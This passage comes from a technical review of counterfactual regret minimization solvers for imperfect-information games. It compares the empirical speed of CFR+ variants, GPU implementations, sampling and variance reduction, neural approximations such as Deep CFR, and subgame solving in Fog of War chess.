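HPCFR+, the CFR version of half-prediction RM+, has the best overall record. Against PCFR+ alone, it needed fewer iterations in 20 cases and more in six, with seven draws. By running time, it won 22, lost six and drew five. Some of the wins were large. In a pursuit–evasion game with 2,100 information sets, HPCFR+ reached 10⁻⁹ within 160 iterations, while PCFR+ had not reached it after 50,000. In liar's dice with five-sided dice, PCFR+ needed about eight times as many iterations as HPCFR+ to reach 10⁻⁶.

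The clearest exception was Battleship, where HPCFR+ needed 1.7 to 2.8 times as many iterations as PCFR+, depending on the target. It also needed almost twice as many to reach 10⁻⁶ in a version of Leduc with nine ranks. Its only other losses, in Kuhn and standard Leduc, were narrow.

The measured ranking doesn't simply follow the theoretical guarantees. Half prediction has a 1/T guarantee in matrix games under alternating updates, but so does the method behind IR-PCFR+, which never finished first by running time. SAPCFR+ tied with HPCFR+ for the most first places by iterations, even though nobody has proved that its local learner converges under alternating self-play. That learner appeared slow in the enormous matrix game mentioned earlier, but SAPCFR+ still converged fast on ordinary benchmarks.

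The totals give more weight to games in which solvers can reach high accuracy. In the comparison between HPCFR+ and PCFR+, Kuhn poker counts three times and each of the three hold'em endgames only once, because neither solver reached 10⁻⁶ in the endgames. PCFR+ needed 18% to 39% more iterations than HPCFR+ to reach 10⁻³ in those endgames. DCFR+ was the fastest of the six solvers in all three endgames but had the fewest top-three finishes overall, so the best solver for poker may not be a good choice for other games.

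The number of information sets is a poor guide to difficulty. A 13-rank version of Leduc has 19,656 information sets, and liar's dice with six-sided dice has 24,576. Within 100,000 iterations, HPCFR+ and PCFR+ both reached 10⁻⁶ in the Leduc game, but neither did in liar's dice.

### What faster hardware changes

Graphics processors speed up iterations mainly in large games. Small games don't contain enough work to keep the processor busy, so the fixed overhead of starting each operation takes up most of the running time. Kim and Sandholm's program took 360 times as long as OpenSpiel's C++ version in Kuhn poker and 1.9 times as long in Leduc. In a Battleship game with 52 million positions, it was about 4,100 times faster according to their results table, though their introduction gives a maximum of 3,413.

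Li and Huang found a similar pattern when they compared their GPU program with LiteEFG, an optimized solver that uses one CPU thread. In Kuhn poker, LiteEFG took 0.008 milliseconds per iteration and their program took 0.113. In the two-round hold'em endgame, LiteEFG took 102 milliseconds and their program took 0.4.

In liar's dice, the newer of the two graphics-processor programs reached an exploitability of 0.0027 in 0.8 seconds, while Kim and Sandholm's took 20 seconds. Across six games and several accuracy targets, the newer program was between 3.8 and 44 times faster. But on a Libratus endgame with 36 million positions, it was slower, taking 13.9 seconds for 1,000 iterations compared with 11.8 for Kim and Sandholm's. Most of the positions in that game are final ones, so the tree contains little of the step-by-step work that the newer program speeds up.

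The same endgame shows why time per iteration isn't enough to compare solvers. Li and Huang's program completed 200 iterations 870 times faster than LiteEFG, but its exploitability was then 77 chips, compared with 12 for LiteEFG. It needed 1,000 iterations to reach 11 chips, so it was only about 200 times faster for about the same accuracy. With a big blind of 100 chips, 11 chips is about 110 mbb/g, more than 100 times the exploitability of the limit hold'em solution.

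### Leading methods by type of game

In the table, "led" means a method beat the others in that study. The accuracy figures cannot be compared across games with different payoff scales.

| Game | Method that led | Accuracy | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 matrix game and Kuhn poker | Last iterate of optimistic OMD or FTRL, against CFR and CFR+ | Gap up to 12 orders of magnitude smaller | Farina and colleagues, dilated regularizers |
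| Leduc, 10 cards | CFR+, against optimistic methods | Smaller gap than optimistic FTRL | Farina and colleagues, dilated regularizers |
| Battleship, 1,000 iterations | PCFR+ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | Li and Huang |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards, 1,000 iterations | PCFR+ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | Li and Huang |
| Pursuit–evasion | HPCFR+, against PCFR+ | 10⁻⁹ | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Liar's dice, five-sided dice, up to 50,000 iterations | HPCFR+, against PCFR+ | 10⁻⁹ | Nguyen and colleagues |
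| Leduc, 9 ranks | PCFR+, against HPCFR+ | 10⁻⁶ | Nguyen and colleagues |
| No-limit hold'em, last two rounds, 1,000 iterations | DCFR | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | Li and Huang |
| Three no-limit hold'em endgames | DCFR+ | At least 10⁻³ | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Heads-up limit hold'em, full game | CFR+, with no competitor | 0.986 mbb/g | Bowling and colleagues |

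## Why can a method with the weaker guarantee win in large games?

Guarantees describe the worst case, so CFR+ can converge much faster than 1/√T. Optimistic methods can also do better than their guarantees, so this doesn't explain why CFR+ often beats them. The most plausible reason is that regret matching in effect chooses a suitable step size at every information set. The evidence for this is indirect, because the experiments changed several features of the algorithms at once. Researchers have tested the effect of poor predictions more directly, by weakening the prediction in PCFR+ and leaving the rest unchanged.

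### Constants and worst-case bounds

The bounds a/√T and b/T are equal at T = (b/a)². For example, if a = 1 and b = 10,000, they cross at 100 million iterations, and few runs on large games last that long.

The real guarantees don't always have such constants. In Kuhn poker, CFR's bound on the gap is about 22.6/√T, and the bound for optimistic Hedge over deterministic strategies is 31.8/T. The second bound is lower from about the second iteration on, so the bounds give no reason to expect CFR to win.

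In heads-up limit hold'em, CFR's bound is far from the accuracy that CFR+ reached. Each player can put at most 24 big blinds into the pot, so payoffs have a range of 48. There are three actions and 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets, counting both players. Adding the two regret bounds and halving the result gives

exploitability ≤ ½ · 48 · (3.19 × 10¹⁴) · √(3/T).

After 1,579 iterations, the bound is about 330 trillion big blinds per game, although a player can lose at most 24. CFR+'s strategy had an exploitability of just under 0.001 big blinds per game. The bound would not fall that low until about 10³⁸ iterations.

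A more careful calculation uses the fact that any particular combination of cards is rare, as in the Kuhn example. The probabilities of all the possible hands and boards add up to 1, so the number of information sets in the formula can be replaced by the number of betting sequences after which someone must act, which is 6,378 in limit hold'em. This lowers the bound to about 6,700 big blinds, which is still far more than anyone can lose.

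Which method has the better guarantee also depends on which of these two versions of CFR's bound is used. Optimistic Hedge's bound is smaller than the original version from the first iteration, but it becomes smaller than the sharper version only after more than 10 trillion iterations. Comparing guarantees therefore can't explain the measured results. Both CFR bounds assume that the learners at all information sets do as badly as possible at once, which need not happen in self-play.

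### One step size or many

The 1/T proof for optimistic methods requires a step small enough for the worst case, but this doesn't fully explain why CFR+ can beat them. When Farina and colleagues chose a much larger step for Leduc by hand, CFR+ still had the smaller gap.

A single step size may not suit every decision. Suppose a player faces one decision in every game and another in only one game in 1,000, and at both decisions one action is better by 1. CFR weights payoffs by the probability of reaching the decision, so the counterfactual values at the rare decision differ by only 0.001. Hedge with step 1/2 takes 10 rounds to give the better action a probability of 99% at the common decision, and about 9,200 rounds at the rare one. A step of 500 would suit the rare decision, but at the common one it would make the strategy jump whenever the better action changed.

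RM+ chooses the better action with certainty from the second round at both decisions. Smaller payoffs reduce the regret totals but don't change their proportions. One rare decision has little effect on the gap, but a poker player faces a huge number of rare decisions, and together they make up most of the game.

### The scale-invariance hypothesis

*Extensive-Form Game Solving via Blackwell Approachability on Treeplexes* (Chakrabarti, Grand-Clément and Kroer, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of scale invariance. An algorithm is invariant over the whole treeplex if multiplying all payoffs by the same constant leaves its strategies unchanged. CFR+ and PCFR+ have a stronger, local invariance, which holds even if the constant differs between information sets.

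PTB+ was built to test whether the weaker property is enough. It applies the idea behind PRM+ to the whole treeplex, storing a multiple of a sequence-form strategy and dividing every entry by the same number to recover the strategy. This division cancels a constant that multiplies all the payoffs, but not one that affects only a single information set. In effect, all information sets share one automatically chosen step size.

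The researchers compared PTB+ with CFR+, PCFR+ and an optimistic gradient method on versions of Kuhn, Leduc, liar's dice, Goofspiel and Battleship. All four solvers used alternating updates, and each used its best-performing averaging weights, so neither alternation nor averaging can explain the differences. PCFR+ had the best average strategies overall. PTB+ often converged more slowly than both CFR+ and PCFR+, so invariance over the whole treeplex is not enough to match their speed. Chakrabarti and colleagues proposed that local invariance is part of the explanation.

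They also cite a 2017 study by Noam Brown, Christian Kroer and Tuomas Sandholm in which CFR with other local learners, such as OMD, did not match CFR+. Together, the results suggest that a solver needs both separate learners and automatic step sizes:

| | One learner for the whole treeplex | One learner per information set |
|---|---|---|
| **User chooses the step size** | Optimistic gradient method: slower than PCFR+ | CFR with OMD: slower than CFR+ |
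| **Scale-invariant** | PTB+: often slower than CFR+ and PCFR+ | CFR+ and PCFR+: fast |

PTB+ and PCFR+ also differ in how they calculate the value of later decisions and how they project their totals, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of local invariance. A more direct test would give the optimistic gradient method a well-tuned step at every information set. Chakrabarti and colleagues consider this impossible in practical games, since their Goofspiel game alone has 5.3 million actions. They did test a method that learns a separate step for each action, and it performed worse than PTB+. But its steps can only shrink, so they may have become too small.

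Local invariance can't be the whole explanation, because plain CFR has it too and is usually much slower than CFR+ or PCFR+. It may not be necessary either, since Zhang and colleagues say that a parameter-free form of regret matching performs strongly in practice even though it is not scale-invariant.

### Adaptive optimistic gradient descent

Zhang and colleagues approached the question from the other direction. They gave an ordinary gradient method automatic step sizes and ran it inside CFR. Their method, adaptive optimistic gradient descent (AdOGD), keeps a stored strategy zₜ and plays xₜ, as in optimistic OMD:

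zₜ = Π(zₜ₋₁ + ηₜuₜ),

xₜ₊₁ = Π(zₜ + ηₜ₊₁mₜ₊₁),

where Π moves a vector to the nearest probability distribution and mₜ is the prediction of the payoff vector uₜ. From the second round on, the step size depends on all past prediction errors:

ηₜ = 1/√(‖u₁ − m₁‖² + … + ‖uₜ₋₁ − mₜ₋₁‖²).

Suppose the learner predicts (0, 0) and the first payoff vector is (1, 0). The squared error is 1, so the next step size is 1. If the next three predictions are each off by 0.1 in both entries, the sum of squared errors rises to 1.06 and the step size falls only to 0.97. Accurate predictions therefore keep the steps large. If all payoffs were 1,000 times smaller, the steps would be 1,000 times larger and the strategies would be the same.

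AdOGD's step size resembles the implicit step size of RM+, which is the inverse of the regret vector's length. That length is roughly the square root of the sum of squared regrets. AdOGD uses prediction errors in place of regrets.

On the six small games that Zhang and colleagues tested, AdOGD performed about as well as PCFR+ without using regret matching. They see this result as support for the local-invariance hypothesis and argue that little about PCFR+ remains special.

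But all the solvers in this experiment were scale-invariant, so it could not show what happens without that property. It did not compare AdOGD with the same gradient method run inside CFR with a fixed step. Even if that comparison showed a difference, the cause could be that AdOGD's step differs between information sets or that it changes over time. The games also did not include a hold'em endgame, so the result may not extend to large poker games.

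### Aggressive play

Regret matching can drop a bad action completely after one round, whereas Hedge only reduces its probability. Zhang and colleagues write that practical experience suggests this lack of smoothness is partly why regret matching works well.

Experiments with smoother versions seem to support them. *Asynchronous Predictive Counterfactual Regret Minimization+ Algorithm in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stable and Smooth PCFR+, which keep the regret totals away from zero, were both much slower than PCFR+ on standard benchmarks. Chakrabarti and colleagues found that a smooth version of PTB+ with a 1/T guarantee did no better than PTB+.

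However, smoothing also removes scale invariance. Suppose the payoffs of two actions differ by 0.001 at some information set, and the algorithm keeps the sum of the totals at 1. From an even mixture, the better action's probability rises by only 0.0005 per round, so dropping the worse action takes 1,000 rounds. If the payoffs differed by 1, it would take one round. The smooth versions may therefore be slow because their fixed minimum for the sum is too large for rare decisions, not because gradual play is bad in itself.

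The earlier results for matrix games fit this second interpretation. Each player has only one decision in these games, and Stable and Smooth PRM+ did about as well as PRM+ on random ones. Smoothing can even help in sequential games. Meng and colleagues added the restarts of Stable PCFR+ to three solvers and tested them on two no-limit hold'em endgames. The restarts made two solvers worse but improved the third, which combined discounting with a weaker prediction. That combination beat DCFR in both endgames.

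### Poor predictions

PCFR+ predicts that the last regrets will repeat, and Meng and colleagues suspected that these predictions are poor in some games. When they measured the prediction errors, the errors shrank quickly in Battleship, where PCFR+ is very fast, and slowly in Leduc, where it is not. This correlation alone does not show that the prediction errors cause the difference in speed.

They then changed the strength of the prediction. Their method uses asymmetric step sizes, so that new regrets have their full effect on the stored totals Rₜ, as in PRM+, but a smaller effect on the prediction:

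xₜ is proportional to max(Rₜ + rₜ₋₁/(1 + α), 0).

Setting α = 0 gives PCFR+, and a larger α weakens the prediction. The local regret is at most

√(Σₜ [‖rₜ − rₜ₋₁‖²/(1 + α) + α‖Rₜ₊₁ − Rₜ‖²]).

A larger α reduces the penalty for prediction errors but adds a penalty for movement of the totals. The movement is often much smaller than the error. For example, suppose the totals are (1, 0), the last regrets were (1, −1) and the new ones are (−1, 1). The squared prediction error is 8, but the totals move only to (0, 1), a squared distance of 2.

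If the squared length of a regret vector is at most E, the worst case for each round is 4E/(1 + α) + αE. This is 4E for PCFR+, where α = 0, and 10E/3 for the simple version, SAPCFR+, where Meng and colleagues chose α = 2 by minimizing a slightly looser expression. The exact minimum is 3E at α = 1, which halves the prediction. Nguyen and colleagues later derived the same halving from a different condition. However, RM+ uses no prediction and has a worst case of only E per round, so this calculation can't explain why prediction helps in practice.

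Meng and colleagues ran SAPCFR+ and a version that adjusts α automatically for 5,000 iterations. Both clearly beat PCFR+ in seven of nine small games and matched it in the other two, Battleship and four-card Goofspiel, where PCFR+'s prediction errors shrink quickly. In the two hold'em endgames, their final exploitability was about 70% of PCFR+'s. SAPCFR+ differs from PCFR+ in a single line of code, so these results are good evidence that full-strength prediction slows PCFR+ down in some games.

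The effect is too small to explain all of PCFR+'s weakness in poker, since DCFR still beat both new methods in the endgames. Weaker prediction doesn't always help in poker, since half prediction did worse than full prediction in nine-rank Leduc.

Poor predictions also can't easily explain CFR+'s lead in the 2019 Leduc experiment, where optimistic FTRL had the smaller sum of regrets.

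## Does the fast rate survive sampling and neural-network approximation?

Sampling usually reduces the rate to 1/√T, because random errors in the payoffs don't shrink as the players' strategies stabilize. Variance reduction can restore the 1/T rate in matrix games, but only if the solver can compute exact payoffs from time to time. Neural networks add an approximation error that more iterations can't remove.

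The 1/T proofs assume exact payoff vectors, and computing one in a sequential game generally takes a full pass over the game tree. This is infeasible in the largest games. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) gives the examples of Libratus and its multiplayer successor, Pluribus, whose full game trees were far too large for even a moderate number of passes. Both programs therefore used sampling to compute a strategy for the whole game before play began.

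### Why noise brings back the 1/√T rate

As noted earlier, independent payoff errors of typical size σ add a term of order ησ²T to an optimistic method's regret bound, and no credit for movement offsets it. With the best step size η, the bound on the gap has the form

a/T + bσ/√T,

where a and b depend on the game and the algorithm. If a = 10 and b = 1, the noise term becomes the larger one after 100 rounds when σ = 1, and after a million rounds when σ = 0.01.

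A better algorithm can't remove the noise term, because the samples contain too little information. Suppose a player must choose between a safe action that pays 0 and a gamble with an average payoff of either 0.001 or −0.001 and a standard deviation of 1. The average of N samples of the gamble has a standard error of 1/√N, so it takes a million samples to reduce the error to 0.001. Even then, the average has the wrong sign about 16% of the time. Any solver that learns only from such samples needs about a million of them for an accuracy of 0.001.

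Larger games require more sampled games. *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (2022) gives a lower bound of order √(XAT) on the regret of a player who learns only from T sampled games, where X is the number of information sets and A is the number of actions at each. The regret per game therefore falls to ε only after about XA/ε² games. With 1,000 information sets, two actions and ε = 0.001, that is on the order of 2 billion games.

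### Iterations and samples

A solver can reduce the noise in each iteration by averaging a batch of B independent samples before it updates. The noise falls to σ/√B, so after T iterations the noise term is bσ/√(BT), which depends only on the total number of samples, BT.

With a = 10, b = 1 and σ = 1, a solver can reach a gap of 0.001 with 20,000 iterations of 200 samples each, or with about 1.02 million iterations of one sample each. The batched run uses about four times as many samples but makes 51 times fewer updates, and it can compute each batch's samples in parallel. A fast solver still helps here because a slower method whose bound is 1/√T with exact payoffs needs a million iterations to guarantee the same gap, however large its batches are.

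### Monte Carlo CFR

Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced Monte Carlo CFR (MCCFR) in 2009. It replaces the exact regrets in CFR with estimates that are correct on average. The two main sampling schemes differ in how much of the tree they visit:

- External sampling explores all of one player's actions but draws only one action at each decision by the opponent or chance.
- Outcome sampling follows a single path to the end of the game and divides the payoff by the probability of having sampled the player's own actions on that path.

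Outcome sampling needs less computation per iteration but gives noisier estimates. If the solver samples an action worth 2 only once in 100 iterations, its estimate is 200 in that iteration and 0 in the others. The estimates average to the correct value, 2, but their standard deviation is about 20.

The original analysis bounds the regret of external sampling by 1 + √(2/p) times CFR's bound, with probability at least 1 − p. At 99% confidence, this factor is about 15, so the same guarantee takes about 230 times as many iterations. For outcome sampling, the bound in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* has a further factor of 1/δ, where δ is the smallest probability of sampling any relevant leaf. In a game with 20 two-way choices, all sampled evenly, δ is about one in a million.

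Farina and colleagues proved a better bound that works for any regret minimizer and any estimate that is correct on average. In each round, the regret measured on sampled payoffs differs from the true regret by an amount that averages zero. These differences partly cancel, so their sum grows only like √T. With external sampling, the result is

gap ≤ (R̃₁ + R̃₂)/T + 4Δ√(2 ln(1/p)/T)

with probability at least 1 − 2p, where R̃₁ and R̃₂ are the regrets measured on the sampled payoffs and Δ is the payoff range. The 1/√T term remains even if R̃₁ and R̃₂ stay constant. In Kuhn poker with p = 0.01, this term alone takes 2.4 billion iterations to fall to 0.001. With exact payoffs, optimistic Hedge over deterministic strategies guarantees the same gap after about 32,000 rounds.

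The new bound is much less sensitive to the confidence level. If p is one in a million, the older factor is 1,415 and the new factor, √(2 ln(1/p)), is 5.3. Farina and colleagues also found a way to set the probabilities in outcome sampling so that no sequence is too rare. With these probabilities, the noise term in Kuhn poker is 13 times larger than with external sampling, but each iteration follows only one path.

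One study compared MCCFR with sampled versions of ordinary FTRL and OMD. With external sampling, FTRL did better than MCCFR in most of the five games. With outcome sampling, MCCFR was clearly better in two of four games and close to FTRL in the other two. FTRL and OMD usually needed the best of four step sizes to beat MCCFR. None of the methods was optimistic, so the experiments don't show whether prediction helps under noise.

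Stochastic mirror-prox uses sampled payoffs for both the trial step and the real step. Its guarantee combines a 1/T term with a 1/√T term for the sampling noise. Farina and colleagues describe a 2015 study of the method on sequential games as preliminary.

### Variance reduction

A solver can reduce noise in a game tree by giving each action a baseline, a guess at its value, and sampling only the difference between the actual value and the guess. Suppose an action has baseline b and is sampled with probability q. If the solver samples the action and observes the value v, its estimate is b + (v − b)/q; otherwise it is b. The estimate is correct on average for any baseline. In the earlier example, a baseline of 1.9 for the action worth 2 reduces the standard deviation from about 20 to about 1, so the same accuracy takes 400 times fewer samples. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret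 Minimization* trains a neural network to supply the baselines.

Another option is to change how the solver draws chance events, such as card deals. *Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) replaces independent draws with correlated ones and leaves the rest of external sampling unchanged. Independent draws can be uneven. For example, three draws with replacement from a three-card deck include all three cards only 22% of the time.

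Reducing the noise by a constant factor still leaves a 1/√T rate. For a faster rate, the noise has to shrink as play settles. Farina and colleagues prove that if the sum of the error variances is bounded, sampling adds only a term of order ln ln T to the measured regret.

Carmon, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Variance Reduction for Matrix Games*, achieve a similar effect when the solver knows the matrix. The solver computes the exact payoffs Ay₀ for a reference strategy y₀ and then uses

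Ay = Ay₀ + A(y − y₀).

To estimate the last term, the method samples a column of A with probability proportional to the absolute change in that column's probability between y₀ and y. It multiplies the column by the sum of the absolute changes over all columns, with a minus sign if the sampled column's probability fell. If that sum is 0.01 and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, no entry of the estimate can exceed 0.01 in size. The noise therefore shrinks to zero as y approaches y₀.

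The solver works through a sequence of easier games that penalize moving away from the reference strategies. For each game, it makes two exact payoff evaluations per player and many sampled steps that each require little computation. The table compares the approximate number of operations for a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix with no zero entries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Target gap | Mirror-prox with exact payoffs | Sampling only | Variance reduction |
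|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁸ | 2.4 × 10⁸ |
| 0.001 | 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁹ |
| 0.0001 | 10¹² | 2 × 10¹² | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ |

Sampling alone takes the least computation at low accuracy, but the amount it needs grows like 1/ε². Variance reduction needs computation of order 1/ε, like mirror-prox, but with a smaller constant. *Coordinate Methods for Matrix Games* (2020) also achieves order 1/ε by sampling single entries instead of whole columns, which can reduce the computation further. These results are consistent with the million-sample example because the exact evaluations provide information that the samples lack. In the largest poker games, even one exact evaluation may take too much computation.

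### Neural networks and the error that remains

In a very large game, a solver can't store regrets for every information set. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the table of regrets with a neural network. In each iteration, Deep CFR samples the game tree K times using external sampling and stores the sampled regrets. It then trains a new network on the stored regrets to predict regrets, and uses regret matching to turn the predictions into the next strategy. A separate network learns the average strategy.

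If the memory is large enough, each player's regret per iteration is, with probability at least 1 − p, at most

(1 + √(2/(pK))) · Δ|𝓘|√|A|/√T + 4|𝓘|√(|A|Δε),

where |𝓘| is the player's number of information sets, |A| is the largest number of actions and ε is how far the network's average squared error exceeds the smallest achievable value. The first term is the MCCFR bound with batches of K samples. The second doesn't depend on T, so it remains however long the solver runs. Halving it requires reducing ε by a factor of four.

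The experiments fit this division. Brown and colleagues used flop hold'em, a version of limit hold'em that ends after the second betting round and has more than a billion information sets. With fewer samples per iteration, Deep CFR converged more slowly but reached the same final exploitability. With less training per iteration, it converged at the same speed but to a higher final exploitability. Its best result was about 18.5 mbb/g, compared with 23.5 for neural fictitious self-play, Heinrich and Silver's earlier method. (The published figures are twice as large because they add both players' gains.)

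The network that approximates the average strategy adds its own error. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) avoids this by keeping the regret networks from past iterations. The player draws one at random before each game, which is equivalent to playing the reach-weighted average strategy.

Faster versions of CFR are harder to combine with neural networks. Brown and colleagues chose linear CFR because most faster variants work poorly with approximation error. Resetting negative regret totals to zero may be part of the problem, since it discards downward errors but keeps upward ones. *Bounds for Approximate Regret-Matching Algorithms* (2019) shows that the effect of approximation error on the regret bound depends on the algorithm.

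Resets also prevent a solver from recovering the current totals by averaging stored regrets. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* instead trains each new network on the previous network's output, discounted and reset, plus the newest sampled regrets. Its neural versions of DCFR+ and PDCFR+ converged faster than comparable neural methods in typical test games.

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of neural solvers by exact exploitability. It covers seven methods trained on five games with millions of information sets, in 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each. General-purpose policy gradient methods, which adjust a network directly toward actions with higher payoffs, did best overall. ESCHER, the only method based on CFR, was not competitive in any game. The results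 may not apply to other CFR-based methods or longer runs, and four of the five games were similar to one another.

Neural solvers remain far less accurate than exact ones on games that both can handle. In a check of their code, Rudolph and colleagues measured an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 for one policy gradient method in phantom tic-tac-toe, where players can't see each other's moves. DCFR reached about 0.0004 after 512 iterations with exact payoffs. These figures compare accuracy but not efficiency, because each exact iteration covers a game with about 20 billion positions.

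### Simplified games

Before Deep CFR, researchers usually simplified large poker games through abstraction, which treats similar hands as identical. The solver can converge to an exact equilibrium of the simplified game that is still exploitable in the real one.

Suppose a player is equally likely to hold a good or a bad hand. Calling a bet wins 1 with the good hand and loses 1 with the bad one, and folding earns 0. A player who can tell the hands apart calls only with the good one and earns 1/2 on average. If the abstraction merges them, every strategy earns 0 on average, and a faster solver can't reduce this loss of 1/2. In flop hold'em, Brown and colleagues found that coarser abstractions converged faster but ended with higher exploitability.

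Depth-limited search introduces a similar error by replacing the later part of the game with estimated values. If every estimate is within 0.01 of the correct payoff, an exact solution of the shortened game can have a gap of up to 0.02 when measured with the correct payoffs. Hidden information makes accurate estimates harder because a position's value also depends on what the players believe and how they would continue.

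### Solving subgames during play

Exact solvers are still useful when a program solves a smaller game, called a subgame, during play. Libratus and Pluribus used sampling to compute their initial strategies but exact payoffs to solve subgames.

*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) uses PCFR+ in Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, where players see only the squares their pieces can move to. Obscuro keeps a list of all positions consistent with its observations, samples a few hundred of them and builds a subgame. PCFR+ solves the subgame while other parts of the program extend it, using the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate new positions. With five seconds per move, the search tree averages about 1.07 million nodes.

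Obscuro chooses its move from the last iterate of PCFR+, although theory guarantees convergence only for the average. Zhang and Sandholm measured a typical gap of about half a pawn for the last iterate. That figure covers only the subgame, so it leaves out errors from the sampled positions, Stockfish's estimates and the parts of the game that Obscuro ignores. The method for building subgames also has no general guarantee that it won't make the strategy worse.

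Even so, Obscuro won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked human player. More computation helped, but with diminishing returns. Obscuro scored 56.4% with 1/8 of a second per move against a version with 1/16, and 52.3% with 16 seconds against a version with 8. Position evaluation mattered more, since the full program scored 81.9% against a version that replaced Stockfish's evaluation with a simple formula based on material and visible squares.
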